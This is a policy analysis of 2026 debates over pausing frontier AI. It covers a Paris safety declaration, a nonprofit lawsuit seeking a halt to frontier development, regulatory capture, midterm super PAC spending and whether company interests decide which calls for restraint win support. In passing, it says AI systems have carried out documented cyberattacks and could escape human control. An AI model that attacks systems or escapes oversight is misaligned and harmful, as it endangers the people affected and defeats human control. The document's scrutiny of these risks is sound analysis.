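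In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the leaders by calling for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

Later that week at the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing", according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Amodei, Sam Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, then briefed the Security Council. They requested international cooperation, common standards for tests and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would by itself stop a training run. Amodei told the UN that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

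On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that outsiders can compare them. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with independent evaluation. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI business were not among the first signatories.

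The declaration's stated aim is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", which is the language of risk mitigation. SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, both signed it. Bengio also supports a prohibition on superintelligence.

The European Commission supported the leaders' appeal through its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Commission can already take a dangerous model off the European market, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the appeal calls for companies to stop making models more capable.

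Some communities have paused the construction of data centres, usually because of the centres' demand for electricity, water or land, and the issue was prominent in the American midterm elections. These pauses can make computing scarcer or more expensive, but a company can build elsewhere and continue to train stronger models on the chips it already has. A moratorium on frontier AI development is a different policy, which would forbid that training wherever it took place.

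### Washington after the midterms

President Trump is further from supporting a pause than most American voters are. At the UN in September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and he has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. In AP-NORC's poll, 31 per cent of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67 per cent disapproved. Just under half thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competing with China.

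Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the president has encouraged companies to police themselves but has expressed openness to more guardrails.

Congress had not regulated frontier AI by November, when the Democrats won back control. Swenson notes that the Democrats stress the need for regulation. This makes a federal law more likely, though it may not be strict and Trump could veto it. Voters have given neither party much of a mandate on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job.

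In March, 74 per cent of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. By September, the same share had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking it to impose a halt that no legislature had passed. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

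Accounts of what the plaintiffs want differ slightly. Swenson writes that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) refers only to frontier development in its headline. The difference matters a great deal to a company that also makes small, specialised models.

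The case depends on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices if they have lost money or property as a result. Under this law, a judge can order a company to stop such a practice but cannot award damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks).

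California's frontier AI law does not forbid either practice, so the plaintiffs have to persuade the court that the practices break some other law or are unfair to the public. They rely both on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the executives' own warnings that the technology might wipe out humanity. They argue that companies in other industries are not allowed to make dangerous products and then call the result inevitable. The warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but a forecast of catastrophe does not prove that the companies are breaking the law today. The cyberattacks are more concrete, although a judge might respond to them by ordering better containment.

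If the plaintiffs won the full order, a court would impose a moratorium on five of the leading American developers. The judge would have to decide questions that the 2023 pause letter left vague, such as which models to cover and what would end the halt. Chinese companies could continue, so the order would also test the objection to a unilateral pause.

A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The plaintiffs could affect the debate even if they don't win, because they can demand internal documents if the judge lets the case proceed. Those documents might show how seriously the companies take the risks their executives describe in public.

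## How industry interests are said to decide which call succeeds

Critics on the left and the right suspect that AI companies' commercial interests decide which calls for restraint win support. Internal documents might also show whether they are right. The suspicion combines five claims, each of which predicts something outsiders can look for. One claim concerns open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

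| Claim | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|
| Companies endorse risk mitigation because it costs them little | Their support falls as a measure becomes more expensive or binding |
| Warnings of catastrophe advertise a product's power | The companies with the most to sell give the most warnings |
| Leading companies want rules that smaller rivals and open-weight developers cannot afford | Leaders back expensive rules and oppose exemptions for small firms |
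| A pause helps companies that are behind | Those companies support a pause and the leaders oppose it |
| Pacing preserves the leader's advantage | The leader proposes it and rivals resist |

Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). A policy must harm the public interest, and it must do so because of the industry's influence on officials. Under these conditions, a company has not captured regulators if its lobbying fails, or if it persuades officials to adopt a good rule, even one it gains from.

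### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
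|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with lawmakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or lending computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers, or want to be close to famous executives |
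| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or hosting events with news outlets |

Only four interviews identified donations and gifts as important, although one other expert expected them to become so.

Agenda-setting can be hard to recognise because it may look like responsible behaviour. Some experts worried that when companies publish voluntary rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, lawmakers start from those rules instead of asking what the public needs. A former congressional staffer said companies also prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do.

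*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, explains why AI is prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, and a few firms hold most of the resources and know much more about it than regulators do. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies. The paper warns that public anxiety about safety can make this worse by pushing lawmakers to act in haste.

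Industry has more access to policymakers than its critics do. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI were with industry.

But companies can have access without capturing policy, and most of the experts did not think they had captured American AI policy. The table counts how many people in a small, hand-picked group considered each channel important after seeing a list, so it does not measure how much any channel changed a law.

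### Support for mitigation when it is cheap

Sam Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement but not the pause letter, which he said lacked technical nuance. As Meyer pointed out, the 22-word statement had hardly any more nuance. Signing it also required no action from OpenAI, whereas complying with the letter would have meant stopping the company's most important work. This fits the claim that companies endorse calls that require little of them, but there is also an innocent explanation, since a demand for action needs details that a warning does not.

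OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is stronger evidence. In May 2023 Altman urged US senators to regulate AI. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken the AI Act. The company argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a label that would have brought strict duties. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not apply the label to all such systems. Wei and colleagues likewise found that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

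SB 1047, a demanding California bill that legislators passed in 2024, would have barred companies from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

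SB 53, which became law a year later, mainly requires disclosure. Anthropic backed it, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to federal or European authorities. Anthropic therefore gave more support to the bill that was easier to comply with, while OpenAI tried to reduce its obligations under both bills.

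Companies have also asked for a pause on regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. That spring, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump tried to achieve much the same result by executive order, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. In Europe, more than 40 companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act.

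Most of this record fits the claim about cost. But people can also oppose an expensive rule because they think it is a bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor, who sell no AI models, also oppose restrictive licensing.

In 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and OpenAI held back a large training run while it improved its safeguards. Low cost alone cannot explain either action, but it does explain why so many companies support risk mitigation in general and so few support a particular binding rule.

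### Do warnings of catastrophe sell AI?

In March 2023 Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. The reasoning is that a product powerful enough to end the world must also be worth buying. The Los Angeles Times (2023) repeated the remark when the extinction statement appeared. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, more bluntly called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023).

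Critics made the charge again in June 2026, when Amodei published his proposals for regulation as Anthropic approached a valuation of $1 trillion. The New Republic mocked him for offering to protect humanity from "the products that are making him rich". On the right, the Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* reported that analysts were calling such warnings "doom trolling".

Most of the companies that make the largest profits from AI dismiss warnings about it, though they should repeat them if warnings sold AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has earned more from the AI boom than almost any other, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level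 AI.

Altman's statements also changed in the opposite direction from what this theory predicts. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a famous product and large investors, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct.

Amodei fits the theory better, because his warnings grew stronger as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. But the models had also become more dangerous by then, so a sincere person would have strengthened his warnings too. Unlike ordinary advertising, warnings give legislators a reason to regulate a company, and the nonprofit groups that sued in November cite them against the companies.

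A warning can impress investors even if the person who gives it is sincere. Anthropic's share price rose when the company delayed its next model, and some investors may have liked the caution. An experiment could show whether customers will pay more for a model after reading that it is dangerous. Until someone runs one, it is plausible that warnings help with marketing as a side effect, but the claim that executives give them for that reason is weak.

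### Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford

A third suspicion is that leading companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says in its subtitle that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Economists have studied this kind of regulatory capture since the 1970s. A $10 million licence fee that a company with billions in revenue could easily pay would put a start-up out of business.

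Large companies have mostly lobbied for weaker rules, as they did with the EU's AI Act and SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, but that law's main duties apply only to large companies, so it burdens Anthropic and spares small competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers to competition in recent decades.

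Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three thought a regulatory barrier hardly mattered, because a single training run could cost a billion dollars and few newcomers could afford that anyway.

The former congressional staffer described a subtler method, in which a large company may ask lawmakers to require what it already does, so that the rule adds little to its own expenses but forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic's 2026 proposals fit this description, since the company already tests its models, publishes a safety framework and has promised to admit embedded evaluators. The proposals apply only above a threshold of training compute, so the rivals that would have to change most are other large companies with weaker practices, not start-ups.

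Open-weight developers have more reason to worry. Anthropic wants the government to be able to reverse a release that proves too dangerous, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a rule might keep the most capable open models off the market however much their developers spent on compliance. Companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does, would gain from that. But the inability to recall open models is also a safety problem, so the benefit to Anthropic does not show why it made the proposal.

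Those who accuse others of seeking regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies make this accusation sincerely, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its founders have since spent heavily to elect politicians who favour light regulation.

### Musk and the advantage of being behind

Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023. Nevada records show that he had incorporated his AI company, xAI, on 9 March, shortly before the letter appeared. He announced the company in July.

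The pause would not have held xAI back, because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had no system at all. The six months would have ended in late September, and xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Grok's underlying model scored below GPT-4 on the company's own tests. Musk could therefore have followed the letter in full and still built everything he built that year, while OpenAI got no further ahead.

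The journalist Natasha Lomas made a similar argument about OpenAI. As Salon quotes her, the extinction statement steered policymakers towards risk mitigation instead of a pause, "which would risk freezing OpenAI's lead". This makes sense only if she meant that a pause would stop the lead from growing, since OpenAI would have had a reason to support a pause that simply preserved its lead.

So both companies' positions matched their interests. But Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, when he called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, although xAI was training large models that the bill would probably have covered. Other actions fit his interests better. He kept building AI after his call for a pause failed, and he did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition, when xAI was a leading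 developer with more to lose.

A pause would have helped companies that were behind OpenAI, which may partly explain why Musk signed the March 2023 letter, but it does not explain the letter's support as a whole. Google and Meta were also behind, yet their leaders did not sign. Emad Mostaque, who ran the smaller company Stability AI, did sign, but most of the letter's supporters had no AI company to protect.

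### Who would gain from pacing?

By 2026 Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei's fear is genuine but argues that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". At the time, Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a market worth $30 trillion, and the shares began trading two months later.

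Whether pacing would preserve a lead depends on which models it covers. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival, and both must wait 60 days before using each new model for research. Both would slow down by about the same amount, so Anthropic would stay ahead. If the rule covered only models that advance the frontier, the rival could use its new models immediately until it caught up, and Anthropic's lead would shrink. Amodei has proposed covering models with "significantly greater capabilities", which could mean greater than the company's own last model or greater than any company's.

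Anthropic loses a little of its lead by running its 14-day experiment, because the experiment doesn't bind anyone else. It loses more by delaying pretraining for at least six weeks. These steps count against the view that Anthropic proposes only what helps it, though both are small.

Altman and Musk, who run rival companies, both welcomed Amodei's plan within days, which they would have had little reason to do if it simply preserved Anthropic's lead. They may have expected a slowdown to help all the established companies against newcomers, or expected that they would never have to carry out the plan. They may also have shared Amodei's fear.

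The claim is plainly true of China. Amodei wants to deny Chinese companies advanced chips while democracies coordinate, and he says this would preserve the American lead.

### Can embedded evaluators be independent?

Karpf's most specific objection is to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. He argues that the government forces banks to admit supervisors and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and can ask them to leave.

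He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from people who have invested in Anthropic, their pay depends on the company's success. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing similar work beside them, many will eventually apply for a job there, and hoping to be hired gives them a reason to write lenient reports.

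Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, as a suitable evaluator. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who calls METR "not meaningfully independent" and understaffed, and says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf adds that AI safety is a very small community. Wei and colleagues heard a similar worry that auditors in general attend the same events as the people they assess and may come to think like them.

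Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The example supports his point about pay better than his point about government. American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, and Andersen still approved misleading ones. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

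A legal duty to admit evaluators is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Amodei's November outline would create one, which would address Karpf's complaint that access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. It would also leave companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, and Karpf had wanted stronger liability. The evaluators' independence would still need separate rules. A regulator could pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, bar them for a year or two from joining a company they had assessed, and let them publish findings without its approval. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors and stricter limits on officials who leave to join the industry.

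Until such rules exist, the best evidence that an evaluator is independent would be a critical report it published against a company's wishes. A run of favourable reports would be weaker evidence, since it could reflect either the company's care or careless evaluation.

### What election money bought in 2026

American companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to super PACs, political committees that may spend freely on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. Much of the money went to two networks that opposed each other, although the Center presents it as one industry drowning out the public.

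| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $40 million to an associated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Aim | Light regulation, under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

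Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores's race.

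Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future may have frightened other legislators, but it did not get a congressman who opposed AI safety laws. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the race, and its candidate lost.

The general election went no better for Leading the Future. The group spent $4.8 million, its largest outlay on a competitive race, backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concludes that pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories. Altman himself said in October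 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. This suggests the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than the networks' spending. The money may still have led candidates to avoid the subject or helped the networks get meetings after the election, but vote counts would not show either effect.

Neither network's stated aims include a halt. They fought over whether regulation should be light or somewhat stronger, so their money widened the debate about risk mitigation without bringing a moratorium into it. This is the strongest argument that industry money limits which calls are considered. But a moratorium might have been missing from these campaigns anyway, because politicians seldom campaign on a policy that the president and both parties' leaders have not endorsed.

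### Who pays the campaigners?

The standard that critics apply to AI companies should also apply to safety groups. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's allies support organisations that publicise AI's possible harms. To judge such a link, it helps to ask whether the donor would gain if the campaign succeeded, whether the group's position follows the donor's interest, and whether the group has ever acted against that interest.

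Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic funds, does worst on these questions. It campaigns for "mitigating major AI risks", according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), which is close to Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its two $20 million donations can be used to influence an election, but this restriction is weak because money for a group's education work frees other donors' money for campaigns. The group does have other backers. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), when Anthropic had given $20 million. After Anthropic's second donation in July, its share of the total was at most two-fifths.

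In 2023 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated that the extinction statement might be connected to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times asked about the Center's funding and did not get an immediate answer. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's records list about $5 million for the Center in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This looks like the sort of link Crozier describes. But in November 2026 the Center organised the statement that called Anthropic unsafe and published it the day before the company's shares began trading, which a group serving Anthropic's investors would be very unlikely to do.

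The Future of Life Institute has similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Musk was an early donor, and Vitalik Buterin gave the Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The Institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, even though a ban would damage both Anthropic and xAI. Two of its leaders also signed the statement against Anthropic. Its position follows its founders' beliefs much more closely than its donors' investments.

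Safety groups that raise money to prevent a catastrophe also have an interest at stake, since they would lose income and standing if their donors stopped fearing one. This gives them a reason to stress alarming evidence, just as Nvidia has a reason to play it down, so claims from both are worth checking.

### When a motive matters

People who defend the companies' sincerity point out that the fear of advanced AI existed before the companies did. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the early 2000s, and Altman and Musk both gave warnings before they founded OpenAI. This is good evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots. It is weaker evidence about what they say now, since executives can turn a sincere belief into a useful slogan.

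Employees have also made some personal sacrifices. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before its shares began trading. Those who signed the July 2026 statement gave up much less, and many probably owned shares in the companies they wanted to slow. But many of the first signatories hid their names, which they would not have done if the campaign had served only their employers.

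The companies' disagreements count against any theory that treats them as an industry with a single plan. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI tried to soften its effect. Anthropic and OpenAI's president also funded opposing political networks. Each company may still be serving its own interests, but those interests have not led them to the same call.

Proving that someone has a motive for making an argument would not refute it. AI might escape control even if Amodei profits from saying it could, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence of that risk no matter who mentions it. Amodei has a large stake in the outcome, so Lawfare advised policymakers to consider his views with "a degree of healthy skepticism".

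Scepticism is most useful when outsiders have to take an executive's word. Anyone can examine Amodei's reasons for a waiting period, but few people outside Anthropic can check his statement that AI has been drastically speeding up its own development since the summer, so his interest in being believed matters more for that statement. Such an interest also matters when a company says its models are safe.

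### Has the industry's influence on framing been shown?

Of the five claims, the one about cost has the best support, but it explains only which calls companies endorse. It would also explain which calls everyone else comes to prefer if the companies' endorsements or lobbying changed how officials and the public see the choice between a pause and risk mitigation.

There is some direct evidence of industry influence on particular texts. OpenAI helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for the means to slow AI development but not for a slowdown itself. Time found that EU lawmakers made several of the changes OpenAI had proposed to the AI Act. But other companies and some governments wanted similar changes, so OpenAI's request may not have been decisive.

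Evidence about the wider debate is indirect. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of a race with China makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic, and Wei and colleagues' experts often heard lobbyists invoke that race. President Trump invokes it too, but his long-standing rivalry with China could have led him to do so without any influence from AI companies. He also kept opposing a slowdown after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for one, which is hard to explain if AI companies control how Washington frames the question.

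The public may prefer a slowdown to a halt for reasons other than the industry's influence. People often choose a middle option, and many wanted slower development years before the companies did. The industry's influence on framing is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given how much access the industry has.

Researchers could test whether industry interests decide which call succeeds by comparing companies' private submissions with successive drafts of a law. If a moratorium or a power to block training disappeared from a draft soon after companies objected, and nobody else had asked for the change, that would be much better evidence of industry influence than the fact that the result suits a company's interests.
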